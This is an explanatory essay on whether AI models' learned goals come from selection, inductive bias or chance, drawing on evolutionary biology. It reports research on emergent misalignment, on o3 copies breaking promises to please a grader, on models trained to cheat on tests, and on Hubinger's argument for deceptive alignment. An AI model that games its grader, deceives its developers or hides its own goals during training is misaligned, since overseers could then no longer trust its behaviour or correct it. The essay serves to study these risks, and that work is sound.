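The fine-tuning data contained no harmful answers to unrelated questions, so training never rewarded them directly. The model could have learned to write insecure code and otherwise stayed the same. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that this narrow solution is harder to reach than the general one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, say this argument rests on measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights fits the data well, and stable if small disturbances do not spoil the fit. A model that misbehaves only when it writes code needs some way to confine the misbehaviour, much as the coin-seeker needed extra switches.

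Zhang and colleagues searched for alternative solutions by fine-tuning one model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell, which might lead a run to a different minimum, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better conduct on other questions. The largest such advantage was small, and it shrank as they added more questions, as we would expect if most of it was sampling noise.

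They found no clearly better alternative, but note that their runs may all have ended in the same minimum, or in different minima that all cause the problem. They searched this way with only one model and one dataset. The search would also have missed a narrow solution with a slightly higher training loss, which is where the efficiency argument gives reason to look for one. The result fits the claim that narrow solutions are hard to reach, but it doesn't show that none exists.

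Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer stronger evidence of inductive bias, because they could predict before any fine-tuning which questions would elicit harmful answers. They measured how far the original model's representation of each of 822 questions lay from the average representation of the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a question was, the more harmful the answers became, with an average correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and used the layer that gave the best result, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. Luck in the fine-tuning run can hardly explain a pattern that is visible in the model beforehand, though luck in pretraining might, since each model comes from one pretraining run.

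Haseeb and Tahir also found agreement inside the fine-tuned models. They ranked 368 attention heads by how strongly each one pushed the model's internal state towards misaligned answers, and three of the top five were the same in the medical, finance and sports models. Three lists of five heads picked at random would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. In a test with just nine questions, they restored the top five heads' original outputs, and misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. All three models started from the same pretrained weights, so another pretraining run might have led to different heads.

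The internal agreement also has limits. Earlier work had found that models misaligned by different datasets share one internal direction of change. Li, Dai and colleagues confirmed this for advice datasets. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity was 0.77 between medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

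### Overtrained, or fragile?

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning and found that misalignment appeared late. In five of the seven runs with a significant effect, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task without detectable misalignment. They therefore call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of training for too long. The timing varied with the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last copy without detectable misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other, and that second copy had learned only 75% of the task. The researchers counted misalignment as detectable only when a copy differed significantly from the one trained on secure code, so they may have missed small differences.

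An effect can appear late in training without being an accident. If longer training produces it in run after run, the length of training is a cause, and developers can change how long they train.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. Training on 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and prevent the second round of bad advice from bringing it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They also found that a sudden turn in the weights, which others had reported as a sign of the onset of misalignment, did not reliably accompany the change in behaviour.

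The form of the data also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues found that rewriting the same content in a different format reduced the effect by about half on average, and that advice generally produced more misalignment than code. Results like these show that the effect is fragile, in that small changes to the training recipe can weaken or remove it. Nobody has shown that it is contingent, which would mean that it comes and goes mainly with the seed.

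The kind of misconduct a model develops is harder to explain. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which behaviours had increased. They used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

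### Which explanation fits which part?

| Part of the effect | What happens across runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing insecure code | Appears whenever training succeeds | Selection |
| Harmful answers to unrelated questions | Recur in some models and are absent in many | Inductive bias, perhaps with some selection |
| Which questions elicit harm | Partly predictable before fine-tuning | Inductive bias |
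| Severity and time of onset | Vary with the seed | Chance, within limits set by the recipe |
| Kinds of misconduct | Vary between models and datasets | Unknown without more seeds |

The harmful answers to unrelated questions are the hardest part to classify. Inductive bias is the cause if a narrowly misaligned model would fit the training data just as well but training seldom produces one. But a generally misaligned model may fit the data better within the number of steps that developers allow. Zhang and colleagues' finding that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell is compatible with this. Training would then favour general misconduct because it improves performance on the code, and the harmful answers elsewhere would spread by what Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to build a model that misbehaves only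 in its code and compare its training loss with that of a generally misaligned model after the same number of steps.

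## What pattern across runs would favour selection over chance?

Suppose a researcher trains the CoinRun agent ten times, and eight of the agents run past the coin. That seems like more than luck, but how strongly it counts against chance depends on what each explanation predicts. Elliott Sober worked out the logic of such comparisons for evolution, where researchers usually have only one outcome to study.

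### An improbable outcome does not refute chance

A trait's low probability under drift doesn't refute drift, because its probability under selection may be lower still. In *Is Drift a Serious Alternative to Natural Selection* (2005), Sober rejects the common argument that drift would almost never produce a complex, useful trait, so the trait must have another cause. Improbable things happen constantly. Anyone who tosses a coin 20 times gets a sequence that had a probability of about one in a million, and this doesn't show that the coin was biased.

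On Sober's view, evidence can only favour one hypothesis over another, which it does when that hypothesis makes the evidence more probable. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence under selection / probability of the evidence under chance

If a trait has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under drift and 1 in 10 under selection, it is 100 times as likely under selection, which makes it strong evidence for selection. If its probability under selection is only 1 in 10,000, it is 10 times as likely under drift, and so is evidence for drift.

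The probability that selection was the cause depends on both the ratio and how plausible selection was beforehand. Someone who thought chance ten times as probable as selection, and then found evidence that favoured selection by a ratio of 100, should now think selection ten times as probable as chance.

### The polar bear's fur

Sober's main example is the average length of polar bears' fur. He imagines 1,000 replicate populations that start with the same average and evolve separately. Under pure drift, their averages form a bell curve that stays centred on the starting length and grows wider with time. Under selection plus drift, the curve moves towards the length that gives the highest fitness. It also stops widening, because selection pulls back populations that stray too far.

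To see how the comparison works, suppose the ancestors had 4 cm fur and the optimum is 10 cm. After a long time, let the standard deviation between populations be 4 cm under pure drift and 1 cm under selection plus drift. The height of each curve at the bears' present fur length then shows how well that hypothesis predicts it. Sober distinguishes four cases:

| Fur length today | Position | Which hypothesis the evidence favours |
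|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | At the optimum | Selection, by 12 to 1 |
| 8 cm | Moved towards the optimum but short of it | Drift, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 12 cm | Past the optimum | Selection, by 4 to 1 |
| 2 cm | Moved away from the optimum | Drift, by trillions to 1 |

Fur of 8 cm is a poor fit for selection, even though the bears have moved two-thirds of the way to the optimum, because these numbers allow more than enough time for selection to bring the population to 10 cm. With less time, the fur length expected under selection would still be short of 10 cm, and fur of 8 cm could favour selection. Deciding the two middle cases therefore requires estimates of the ancestor's fur length, the strength of selection and the time available.

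Biologists also need to work out the best length independently of the length the bears have. If they assume the two are the same, they have assumed part of what they are trying to show.

Researchers who train networks have the advantage of knowing the starting weights and the reward, and they can produce the 1,000 replicates that Sober could only imagine. Training 1,000 of the small maze agents at 40 minutes each would take about four weeks on one graphics processor.

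The comparison with fur is imperfect because two goals can tie for the best training score. When coin-seeking and going right earn exactly the same reward, selection has no single optimum to move towards, so the selection hypothesis doesn't predict which goal the model will learn.

### What can ten runs show?

A goal is often closer to a choice between two options than to a length in centimetres. Call going right A and seeking the coin B. If each run has a probability p of producing A, the probability that exactly eight of ten runs produce A is

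45 × p⁸ × (1 − p)²

where 45 is the number of ways to choose which eight runs they are. This gives 30.2% if p is 80% and 4.4% if p is 50%, so the likelihood ratio is about 7. The table compares this with other results.

| Result | Hypotheses compared | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, which produces A | Always A, against an even chance | 2 |
| 10 runs, all A | Always A, against an even chance | 1,024 |
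| 10 runs, 8 of them A | 80% tendency, against an even chance | 7 |
| 100 runs, 80 of them A | 80% tendency, against an even chance | About 230 million |
| 10 runs, 8 of them A | 80% due to selection, against 80% due to inductive bias | 1 |

A single model can favour selection over chance by at most 2 to 1, but ten runs can be decisive if they all agree. However, a single run that produces B would refute the hypothesis that training always produces A.

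The last row shows the most serious difficulty. If inductive bias alone leads 80% of runs to A, then getting A in eight of ten runs is exactly as probable with selection as without it. The ratio of the two probabilities stays at 1 however many runs are added, because each run multiplies it by 1.

Assuming an even chance is therefore only one way to state the chance hypothesis, and often an arbitrary one. To find out how often A appears without a reward advantage, researchers have to train some runs in which it has none.

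Likelihood ratios can also mislead when someone chooses a hypothesis to fit the data. In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), the philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses an example from the statistician Richard Royall, in which someone draws the ace of diamonds from a shuffled deck. This draw is 52 times as probable if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds as it is if the deck is normal. Whatever card is drawn, the same ratio favours a deck made up entirely of that card over a normal one.

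Royall accepts that the card is strong evidence for the trick deck, and thinks we remain unconvinced only because such decks are so rare. Mayo takes the example as a reason to reject likelihood ratios as an account of evidence, because a method that always finds strong evidence against a normal deck, even when the deck is normal, doesn't test anything.

The 7 to 1 result has a mild form of this problem, because 80% is the rate that best fits eight runs out of ten. If the selection hypothesis allowed any rate from 50% to 100%, all equally probable, the ratio would fall to 4 to 1. With any rate from 0% to 100%, it would fall to about 2 to 1. Researchers can claim the full 7 to 1 only if they had a reason to predict 80% before they trained the ten agents.

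### Looking for rare outcomes

If an outcome occurs in a fraction q of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an outcome occurs in one run out of 500, about 1,500 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In general, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the fraction of runs in which the outcome occurs. Training 1,500 maze agents would take about 1,000 hours on one graphics processor, or 60,000 hours if each run took 40 hours, as in the original mazes.

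The same formula shows that a few matching runs can't exclude much. Even if ten runs all produce A, B could still occur in as many as 26% of runs, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If 100 runs all produce A, the limit is about 3%. A single odd agent among 512, like the one in the maze experiments, also leaves the rate uncertain. It is compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90.

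### Adaptation, chance and history in bacteria

Microbiologists can run Sober's imagined experiment on a smaller scale, because bacteria reproduce quickly and survive freezing. In *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*, Travisano, Mongold, Bennett and Lenski (1995) used such an experiment to separate those three influences on how a trait evolves.

They began with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had come from one ancestor and had evolved separately for 2,000 generations with the sugar glucose as food. From each population they took one bacterium and used its descendants to start three new populations. All 36 new populations then evolved for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. The researchers measured fitness and cell size at the beginning and at the end, and interpreted the results as follows:

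- **Adaptation** is the change in the average of all 36 populations.
- **Chance** is the variation between populations that had the same founder, since these began identical and lived in identical conditions.
- **History** is the variation between the 12 groups, beyond what chance within the groups would produce.

The founders differed considerably in how well they grew on maltose, because nothing had selected for that ability while they lived on glucose. After 1,000 generations, most of these differences had disappeared, so adaptation was the main influence on fitness. History and chance mattered much more for cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness. A second experiment showed the same contrast between the two traits.

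Later work complicates the result for fitness. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues found that both distant ancestry and recent adaptation can have lasting effects on fitness. Blount et al. (2018) reviewed such experiments in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* and concluded that repeatable outcomes are common when researchers define them broadly, for example by which genes change rather than which exact mutations occur. They also suggested that selection becomes less able to make lineages converge as the lineages accumulate differences.

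### The same design with training runs

A developer could copy the bacterial experiment by taking several pretrained models from one recipe and giving each the same post-training several times with different seeds. The pretrained models correspond to the 12 bacterial founders, whose differences came partly from luck during growth on glucose. Luck in pretraining likewise counts as history here.

Here is an invented example with four pretrained models and three post-training runs of each. Post-training rewards correct answers and ignores apologies.

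| Pretrained model | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Apologies before | Apologies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 88%, 90%, 92% | 30% | 25%, 30%, 35% |
| Q | 40% | 89%, 91%, 93% | 40% | 35%, 40%, 45% |
| R | 60% | 87%, 89%, 91% | 60% | 55%, 60%, 65% |
| S | 80% | 88%, 90%, 92% | 75% | 70%, 75%, 80% |

The average share of correct answers rises from 50% to 90%. Runs from the same pretrained model typically differ from their group's average by 2 points, and the group averages differ no more than this chance variation would produce, so history has no detectable effect on accuracy. The average share of apologies does not change. Chance contributes a standard deviation of 5 points and history about 20, so the best predictor of how often a model apologises is which pretrained model it came from.

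Chang and colleagues used a nested design of this kind to study refusals, with pretraining data varied as a further level. The variance shares given earlier for data, run and post-training seed come from that study.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The small set of adjustable weights added to each checkpoint also started out identical. The checkpoints still ended with different results. The same answers earned rewards in both runs, so luck in the rewards cannot explain the difference. It must come from what the checkpoints had already learned.

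Real training runs also show different patterns for different traits. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights three times, using the same recipe but different seeds. Changing the seed affected the test scores more than any change the team tried to the data or recipe. But every run reasoned entirely in Greek, and the average length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The seed's effect on behaviour therefore depended on what was measured.

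In the bacterial experiment, fitness is the closest equivalent of the training score. Selection acts directly on both, so it is unsurprising that replicates reach similar values. A goal that earns no extra reward in training is more like cell size, and similar training scores give little reason to expect that runs will share such a goal.

Travisano and colleagues used "adaptation" for a change in the overall average. Mutation bias could cause such a change as well as selection could, just as inductive bias can in training. If all four pretrained models had begun to apologise more often, the design would have shown that post-training had a consistent effect, but not that the reward caused it.

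### Restarting from the middle

Microbiologists can also thaw samples from different points in a population's past and let each evolve again. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) explain how to apply this method to computer programs that evolve solutions to problems in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*. The researcher restarts the process many times from each saved point, each time with a new seed, and records how often a given outcome appears. A sharp rise between two points shows roughly when the outcome became likely.

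The best-known case is a population of *E. coli* that evolved the ability to feed on citrate. Replays of its evolution showed that earlier mutations had made this ability more likely to arise. An event can make an outcome more likely without improving performance when it occurs. In a demonstration with evolving programs, Ferguson and Lalejini found that the chance of eventual success could rise without any increase in fitness.

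A researcher might train an agent on CoinRun, save it at ten points during training, and restart it 20 times from each. If half of the restarts from one point end up going right, but 19 out of 20 do from the next, the agent's goal was largely settled between those two points. Frankle and colleagues used a similar method to find when a network settles into a basin, but they compared losses rather than goals.

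Replays are most informative for rare outcomes. Ferguson and Lalejini contrast a result that appears in all 50 populations with one that appears in only one of 50. The common result was practically certain from the start, so replays would reveal no turning point.

One suggested way to save storage is to run the original populations without detailed records, then repeat an interesting one exactly with the same seed. This may fail for large networks, since Chang and colleagues pretrained language models again with the same seed and got different models. A developer who might want to replay a run has to save checkpoints the first time.

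### Changing the reward

Running more seeds cannot show whether a behaviour comes from the reward or from inductive bias. To find out, researchers have to change the reward and see whether the proportion of runs that produce the behaviour changes too. If eight of ten runs produce behaviour A when it has a reward advantage, and only two of ten do so when it has none, the results are about 47 times as likely under separate rates of 80% and 20% as under a common rate of 50%. If eight of ten runs produce A in both cases, the reward advantage probably had little to do with it.

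*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers raised the accuracy of the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Without the random-reward runs, a researcher could have repeated the training with many seeds, seen an improvement every time, and wrongly credited all of it to rewarding correct answers.

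Researchers disagree about why random rewards worked. One explanation is that clipping, which limits how far a training step can change the probability of an answer, may strengthen the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On problems it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Other researchers argue that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that strong enough models outside the Qwen family can also improve under random rewards.

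*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds a more mundane cause. The base model did much worse when researchers put each question in the official chat format, and much of the apparent gain from training came from the model getting used to that format. Random rewards barely helped a Llama model or made it worse. The reward was equally uninformative for both models, so the different results must come from differences that existed before this training. Blount et al. would lead us to expect such different results from lineages that have grown far apart.

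The type of change to the reward also matters. In *LocusRL* (2026), a model learned a competitive game from a reward for the final result plus a smaller reward for following certain rules along the way. When the researchers reversed the sign of the smaller reward and changed nothing else, play became much worse with all three seeds. But adding the smaller reward with its normal sign produced no better play than rewarding the final result alone. Reversing a reward shows that the learner responds to it, but researchers have to remove the reward to find out whether a behaviour needed it.

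One model for each version of the reward is not enough, as Mendi and Bent's three seeds showed. Sanchez and colleagues worked out how much this matters for medical image analysis. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variation between seeds to the usual uncertainty:

total variance = variance from the test cases + δ₁² + δ₂²

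where δ₁ and δ₂ are the standard deviations between seeds for the two methods. If both are 1 percentage point, a model that scores 1 point higher than another has about a 24% probability of coming from the worse method, even with an unlimited number of test cases. Reducing this to 5% takes a difference of at least 2.3 points. Five runs of each method would bring the requirement down to about 1 point. Their own simulations, with realistic numbers of test images, suggest that a convincing difference has to exceed 3 points.

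When retraining a model is too expensive, researchers can sometimes change what it believes about the reward instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives an example in which a model learns that its grader prefers one way of writing a repeated operation in code. If the model then writes code that way, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might assume that the user has the same preference. The researchers therefore give the grader and the user opposite preferences, so that following the grader's preference can no longer be explained as serving the user. This test shows what a trained model pursues, but not whether selection, inductive bias or chance led it to do so.

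### When every seed agrees

A new seed changes only the starting point and data order, within the limits of the training recipe. A small deliberate change to the training may still alter an outcome that every seed reaches. CoinRun agents trained with several seeds ran past the coin, yet Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced this behaviour by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels.

Suppose only one starting point in a trillion leads to a coin-seeking agent. Nobody would find such an agent by changing the seed. But a developer might easily produce one by moving a few coins, or by penalising large weights for only the first hundred steps. These interventions push training towards a coin-seeking agent, so they don't depend on finding the rare starting point by luck.

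Agreement across seeds is therefore good evidence about what another run of the same recipe would produce, but weaker evidence about the developer's next model, which will usually come from a different recipe.

### Behaviours chosen because they are striking

Researchers usually investigate a behaviour because somebody noticed a model doing something strange, rather than picking a behaviour at random and counting how many runs show it. Suppose there are 100 strange behaviours, each of which appears independently in 1% of runs. Any one of them will look remarkable when it is found, because it had only a 1% chance of appearing, but a single model has a 63% chance of showing at least one.

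The run that drew attention to the behaviour should not count as evidence of how common it is. If ten further runs all behave normally, the result is zero out of ten, not one out of eleven. The same applies to test questions that researchers choose for their dramatic answers. Such questions produced a much higher rate of emergent misalignment than a fixed list did.

Ferguson and Lalejini distinguish populations that researchers replay because something surprising happened from those they evolve in order to replay. Both can show when an outcome became likely in one population's history. But a collection of surprises will contain too many rare accidents, so a developer who relied on it would overestimate the role of chance. The opposite error is also possible, because people are less likely to ask why a model does something that every model does. To estimate how often chance explains a behaviour,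 researchers would have to choose the behaviours before training, including dull ones, and count each of them in every run.

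## Should chance be ruled out before a learned goal is explained by selection?

Retraining a model can show whether a behaviour was an accident of one run, but hardly anyone can afford to retrain a leading language model. Researchers explain the goals of such models anyway, often from a single example. The choice of default explanation matters most in these cases, because there is little evidence to overturn it.

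### Stories about finished models

Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who studies how language models change during training, argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who look only at a finished network are prone to unfounded explanations. She compares them to Europeans who once thought that a cuckoo's egg honoured the bird whose nest it was in, and that the bird was glad to feed the chick. Without knowing how cuckoos evolved, they could not easily see that the bird was being tricked.

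For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one kind of image, such as cats. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that preventing such neurons from forming improves performance, even though the network seems to need them to recognise cats. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, describe them as a remnant of early training. These neurons fit poorly with the adaptive explanation that the network has them because they help it, but that doesn't make them an accident of one run.

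Saphra's remedy is to examine copies of the model saved at several points in training. She and her colleagues did this with the two groups of BERT models because one group might only have been learning more slowly and would eventually have joined the other. Comparing the copies can show how a run reached its result, but not whether another run would have reached the same one, because all the copies share the chance events of a single run. Saphra says in the interview that researchers can rarely study more than one run of a large model, and that much research ignores the variation between runs.

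Neither Saphra nor Biderman and colleagues treat chance as the default explanation. Biderman and colleagues mainly want theories that predict what training will produce. Their example is a Madagascan orchid with nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 cm long. In 1862 Darwin predicted the existence of a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it, and naturalists found one more than four decades later. The discovery supported Darwin's adaptive reasoning because his prediction was risky, even though no one had first ruled out drift.

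Biderman and colleagues also describe a prediction that language models are more likely to memorise text seen later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods found one. Biderman and colleagues consider this good science. The later experiments could also have found no effect, so this differs from the habit Gould and Lewontin complained about, of keeping a favourite explanation after it fails, though it could look similar.

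They note that someone who asks which training examples caused a behaviour may want to know what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, or which examples mattered in the run that took place. Questions about goals have the same ambiguity. "Why does this model seek reward?" is about one run, while "Why do models trained this way seek reward?" is about the training recipe. Chance may explain much of why one model seeks reward but little of why models trained this way do.

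### Two versions of the argument about deception

Hebbar and Hubinger, who proposed the definition of path dependence given earlier, describe two extremes. When path dependence is high, small changes to training can greatly alter how the final model behaves in new situations. When it is low, training produces much the same model whatever happens along the way. They point out that high path dependence would make checks halfway through training more reliable, because a trait present then will probably last, but that two companies following nearly the same training process might get different results.

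Evan Hubinger applies this distinction in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which compares three kinds of model that would all get perfect scores. The first has the same goal as its developers. The second aims to do whatever it understands the developers to want. The third, which is deceptively aligned, has goals of its own and behaves well in training so that it can pursue them later. All three behave identically in training, so Hubinger uses inductive bias to work out which kind training would produce.

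If path dependence is high, Hubinger asks which kind of model training can reach in the fewest steps, with the largest improvement at each step. Suppose a model has learned a rough proxy for the intended goal and is still learning about the world. Refining the proxy until it matches the intended goal exactly takes many steps, and each brings a smaller improvement than the last. But if the model has a long-term goal and comes to understand how training works, it can immediately perform perfectly in training by acting as if it had the intended goal. Hubinger therefore expects deception unless the model acquires the right goal before it understands its training.

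If path dependence is low, the order of events doesn't matter, and training finds the simplest model that fits the data. Few goals match the developers' goal exactly, but almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave as the developers want during training, so there are many more ways for a model to be deceptive than aligned. A bias towards fast computation would count against deception, because a deceptive model has to work out that this behaviour serves its goal. Hubinger expects the bias towards simplicity to matter more, and concludes that deception is likely whether path dependence is low or high.

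The first version depends on which changes training favours along the way and on accidents that affect their order, while the second depends only on inductive bias. Neither requires deception to earn more reward by the end of training. Replicate runs could help to tell the two versions apart, because only the second predicts that runs will agree.

Readers have challenged both the argument and the distinction. One objected that a deceptive model also needs an accurate idea of what its developers want, since it has to imitate a model that shares their goal, so it may be less simple than Hubinger assumes. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Hubinger's by examining four properties that deceptive alignment requires, starting with goal-directed behaviour.

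Other readers doubted that training in general has high or low path dependence. Path dependence is probably high in some training processes and low in others, and developers may be able to choose between them. One reader expected it to be greatest where a model's behaviour affects its later training data, as in reinforcement learning. Another noted that low path dependence is especially hard to establish, because researchers would have to show that two models behave alike on practically every input.

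The experiments support these doubts. The 100 copies of BERT all failed on passive sentences but varied widely on sentences with the subject and object swapped, so a single training recipe can have low path dependence for one behaviour and high for another. Hubinger himself treats high and low path dependence as ends of a continuum, and leans slightly towards low.

### Why might reinforcement learning produce reward-seekers?

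A more testable adaptive explanation is that reinforcement learning selects for models that seek reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its answers) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward seeking from reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, although it has no concept of a grader. A language model is seeking reward without hacking it if it considers cheating on a programming test but decides against it because a grader would notice.

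The toy model in *Physics of RL* explains why varied training might favour reward-seeking. In each environment, or type of training task,

average reward = p × r + (1 − p) × l

where p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, r is the average reward for those attempts, and l is the average for the rest. If r is larger than l, training increases p. But training also increases l, as the model learns ordinary skills for each task. The crucial assumption is that the habit of reasoning about reward carries over from one environment to another, whereas many ordinary skills don't.

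In a simplified version of the model, reward-seeking carries over completely and ordinary skills don't carry over at all. With N environments, the push towards reward-seeking is then N × p × (1 − p) × (r − l), and the push on each ordinary skill is (1 − p) × l × (1 − l). The model also gets better at reward-seeking with practice, again in all the environments at once. Suppose r starts at 50% and l at 30%, so the push on each ordinary skill starts at about 0.21. Following the equations forward gives these results:

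| Environments | Share of reward-seeking at the start | First push towards reward-seeking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0002 | Stays rare |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.02 | Stays rare |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 | Takes over |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.02 | Stays rare |

In the first two rows, the model learns each task in the ordinary way before reward-seeking can spread, so reward-seeking loses its advantage. In the third row, reward-seeking spreads quickly enough to keep its advantage.

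The last row shows that chance could still matter, because a tenfold difference in how often two pretrained models reason about reward would be enough to change the outcome. Luck in pretraining might produce such a difference. Chang and colleagues found that it affected which requests their models refused, though they did not measure reasoning about reward. So selection could explain why reward-seeking took over in one run even if it stayed rare in another run of the same recipe.

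*Physics of RL* warns against taking the details of its model seriously. The model divides all attempts into two types and leaves out any disadvantage of reasoning about reward. A network could also, in principle, memorise a good action for every training situation without having any concept of reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Van der Weij and colleagues hope such measurements will let researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. A measurement can show why a trait became more common in one run, but more runs are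 needed to show how often that would happen.

Even if training selects for a general strategy, many goals could lead to it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that the assumptions behind reward-seeking also make several related goals plausible. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a model that wants a high reward number in the log files. If it edits the files without affecting the reward used in training, training won't reinforce its behaviour. If it can't edit them, its best option is to pass the tests, and training will reinforce that. A model that wanted to help its users would also pass the tests, provided the tests are good. Selection explains why these models pass tests, but inductive bias or chance may determine which goal a model ends up with.

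### What a trend within one run can show

Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking in copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two versions of each copy on invented documents. The documents for one version claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while those for the other claimed the reverse. The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often they broke it.

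| Copy of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later copy broke its promise about as often before reading the documents as after, so they did not make it less honest. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. Both sets of documents made the earlier copy break fewer promises. The researchers suggest this may be because any mention of honesty made honesty more prominent.

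Across 14 coding tests with harmless differences of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks, later copies also sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the copies' responses changed little over training. This makes it unlikely that later copies had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

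The experiment is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during this run, but much weaker evidence that it would increase again in another run. Testing each copy hundreds of times makes the measurements more precise, but it doesn't add a second run. The steady trend is not strong evidence either, because an early lead that arose by luck can keep growing, as in Geodesic's toy model, and could look just as steady.

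Other results make an accident less likely. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had been trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Because the models differ in their training, this comparison comes closer to a test of selection, although ordinary training is not meant to reward cheating. Early copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also speculated about what a grader might check. A single unlucky run can't explain similar behaviour in models from two companies. But researchers tend to notice and publish striking examples, which are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is.

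In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3, so this doesn't show that the increase in o3 was an accident. Supporters of the adaptive story could reply that Olmo's training was not varied enough. That may be true, but if they say so only after seeing the result, they are protecting the story in the way Gould and Lewontin criticised. A fair test would keep the amount of training constant, vary the number of environments, and use several seeds for each number. If the adaptive story is right, reward-seeking should be more common in the runs with more environments.

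### The case for presuming chance

Explanations by selection are easy to invent. Hubinger and Wheaton both reasoned about what training would favour, but Hubinger concluded that deception is likely and Wheaton put it below 1%. If later copies of o3 had sided more with users, selection could have explained that too, since serving the user works in many environments. An explanation that could have fit either result gains little support from the one that occurred.

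Presuming chance would make researchers look for a second training run, or at least admit that they don't have one. Without that presumption, researchers may accept a plausible explanation of a leading model's behaviour only because nobody can afford to test it.

The rule also protects developers from relying on good luck. If a model turned out to be unusually honest, a developer who presumed chance would test the next model's honesty from scratch instead of assuming that the same training recipe would make it honest too.

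### The case against

"Chance" is not a testable hypothesis until someone specifies how often it would produce the behaviour. Even for the CoinRun agent, which has only two obvious candidate goals, it was arbitrary to assume that both were equally likely. A language model could have countless goals, and nobody has a list of them with their probabilities.

With only one run, the presumption of chance could also become permanent. A single model hardly ever provides enough evidence to reject chance, so a strict rule would forbid adaptive explanations of leading models however good the other evidence was, just as it would have forbidden Darwin's prediction about the moth.

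Ruling out chance doesn't guarantee the right explanation. The maze agents' preference for the yellow gem was repeatable, but the obvious explanation for it was wrong. A rule that treats chance as the main alternative to selection can also distract researchers from inductive bias.

Mistakes also differ in cost, depending on whether the behaviour is harmful:

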